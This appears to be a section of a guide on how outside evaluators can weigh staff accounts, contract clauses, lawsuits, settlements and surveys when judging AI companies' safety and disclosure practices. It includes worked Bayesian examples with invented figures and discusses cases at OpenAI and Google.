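Staff accounts are evidence about a company's external safety conduct only if the evaluator compares them with what the company did. The evaluator could, for example, choose several recent model releases and incidents at random and draw up a timeline for each, showing when someone first raised a concern, who received it, what they did about it, and what the company later told the public or a regulator.

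The timeline can help an evaluator distinguish between explanations that look alike from outside. If engineers knew about a fault and their managers did not, fear or a bad reporting channel may have blocked the information. If the managers knew and released the model anyway, encouraging more people to speak up might not have helped. The emails that *The New York Times* described suggest this second pattern at OpenAI. If managers knew and the company later told a regulator that nobody had raised a concern, the company was not candid, regardless of the terms in its staff contracts.

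Random choice matters because an evaluator who looks only at known failures will nearly always find an ignored warning. Some timelines should show the system working, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If staff say they are afraid but the timelines show managers regularly acting on their concerns, the evaluator should treat their fear as weaker evidence of poor testing. The fear may still be a good reason to expect that outsiders will hear little.

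### A worked update

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careless about disclosing incidents, then learns that the company forbids staff to talk to outside evaluators without approval. If 30% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones have this rule (these figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 3, and the chance that this company is careless rises from 50% to 75%.

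By contrast, an ordinary NDA leaves the estimate at 50% because 90% of companies in both groups use one. The table also gives the estimate when the evaluator checks for a sign and finds that the company lacks it.

| Sign (invented figures) | Careless companies | Careful companies | Chance of carelessness if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed to talk to evaluators | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
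| Ordinary NDA | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Finding the approval rule moves the estimate by 25 percentage points, but not finding it moves it by only about six, because most careless companies don't have the rule either. An evaluator therefore learns relatively little from finding nothing wrong in the contracts.

The likelihood ratio of 3 in this example may be too high, because real links between staff practices and safety tend to be weaker. Research on safety climate and later injuries, for example, implies a ratio of about 1.4, which would raise an evaluator's estimate from 50% to only 58%. Since nobody knows the right ratio for AI companies, the evaluator should publish the result for several plausible ratios and hold back any conclusion that depends on choosing the highest one.

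An evaluator can handle disputed events in a similar way. Suppose a company says it dismissed a researcher for leaking, and she says it punished her for raising concerns. If real retaliation would raise the chance of carelessness to 75% and a justified dismissal would leave it at 50%, an evaluator who thinks the two accounts equally likely after hearing both sides should estimate 62.5%, the average. This is more accurate than choosing a side, and the evaluator can revise the estimate if a court ruling or an internal document later supports one account.

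### Why related signs should not be multiplied

Suppose the company has a non-disparagement clause as well, and that such clauses also appear in 30% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones. An evaluator can multiply the two ratios only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that a careless company with one sign is no more likely than other careless companies to have the other, and likewise for careful companies. In that case, 3 × 3 = 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the company is careless.

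Contract terms are rarely independent in this way, because the same lawyers often write all of them. In the extreme case, every company that has one clause also has the other. Both clauses then appear together in 30% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones, so the second adds no evidence and the chance that the company is careless stays at 75%. In a less extreme case, 24% of careless companies and 6% of careful ones might have both. The combined ratio is then 24 ÷ 6 = 4, and the chance is 80%.

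The evaluator rarely has the figures for an exact calculation. A reasonable rule is to group signs that probably share an origin and count only the most informative one in each group. All the terms of one exit agreement would form a group. A dismissal, the lawsuit that followed, the newspaper reports about the lawsuit and the low grade an index gave the company because of those reports would form another. An independent body's survey two years later is closer to separate evidence, although some employees may still be reacting to the dismissal.

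### When companies polish the measure

Once companies know what evaluators measure, they can improve their results on those measures without improving anything else. Economists call a version of this problem *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A company could game several of the signs of good practice that the Future of Life Institute describes. One is leaders praising internal critics, which a chief executive could do in a single speech. Another is having few public leaks, which a company could achieve by hunting down leakers. Managers could raise the survey score by reminding staff, just before they answer, how much a bad result would lower the value of their shares. Even without an elaborate plan, a manager whose bonus depends on the score will probably find ways to improve it.

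Evaluators can make it harder for a company to polish its image by varying the survey questions, choosing the interviewees themselves and asking for records that the company created before it knew about the review. They can also give more weight to signs that are hard to fake. For example, releasing hundreds of former employees from old gag clauses lets all of them talk, including those who know something embarrassing. A company with much to hide would risk far more by doing this than by writing a new policy.

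### Grievances unrelated to safety

Employees have many reasons to be angry with their employer. For example, the Future of Life Institute's record on Google includes the case of William Huesman, a former director in its cloud business. He alleges in a lawsuit that after he reported his supervisor's misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work, the supervisor undermined and eventually blacklisted him. Google had not responded to reporters' requests for comment.

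If the allegation is true, it is a serious matter for Google's staff, but it is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind tests its models. It would be stronger evidence if the same executives or investigators also handled safety concerns. For each case, the evaluator should record what the complaint was about, which part of the company it arose in and who dealt with it. The evaluator shouldn't exclude every complaint that isn't about AI, because engineers may notice how the company treated a colleague who complained about something else.

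General discontent can also distort a survey. After layoffs or a pay freeze, staff may give low marks to everything, including safety. The evaluator could check for this by adding a few questions on unrelated subjects, such as pay and office conditions. The company may have a morale problem if all the answers have become more negative, but the evaluator has a better reason to investigate the testing if only the safety answers have worsened.

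### Confidential settlements

Confidential settlements hide cases, so a company that pays for silence may look better in the public record. If one company has five public lawsuits, and another has none but has quietly settled eight similar complaints, an evaluator who counts lawsuits will wrongly rank the second company higher.

The evaluator should ask how many confidential settlements of retaliation claims the company has made, in which departments and in which years. The company can answer without naming anyone. If it won't give the numbers, the evaluator should record the number of cases as unknown. The company could also allow the people who settled to speak to the evaluator in confidence, while still barring them from speaking to the press. A settlement doesn't prove retaliation, since companies sometimes settle weak claims because a trial would cost more.

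### Evidence that has gone out of date

Old evidence can be unfair to a company that has reformed. To reward reforms, the Future of Life Institute advises its reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence. Under this rule, OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements lost half their weight in May 2026.

The two-year cutoff for past cases is easy to apply, but it doesn't track whether the company has changed. An evaluator with access can ask directly whether the company has released people from the old terms, whether the managers responsible have left, and whether anyone has since criticised the company and kept their job. If all three are true, the company might deserve a fresh start after six months. If it has only changed the terms for new staff, former employees may still be keeping quiet under the old ones years later.

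Recent evidence can also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. The Straits Times reports that on 11 September 2026 Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed him, though it says his opinions had nothing to do with it. A week later, he and the two others said that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns. An anonymous staff survey in the week of his post might have found many colleagues who felt as he did then, but an evaluator would have needed to repeat it in October before relying on the result.
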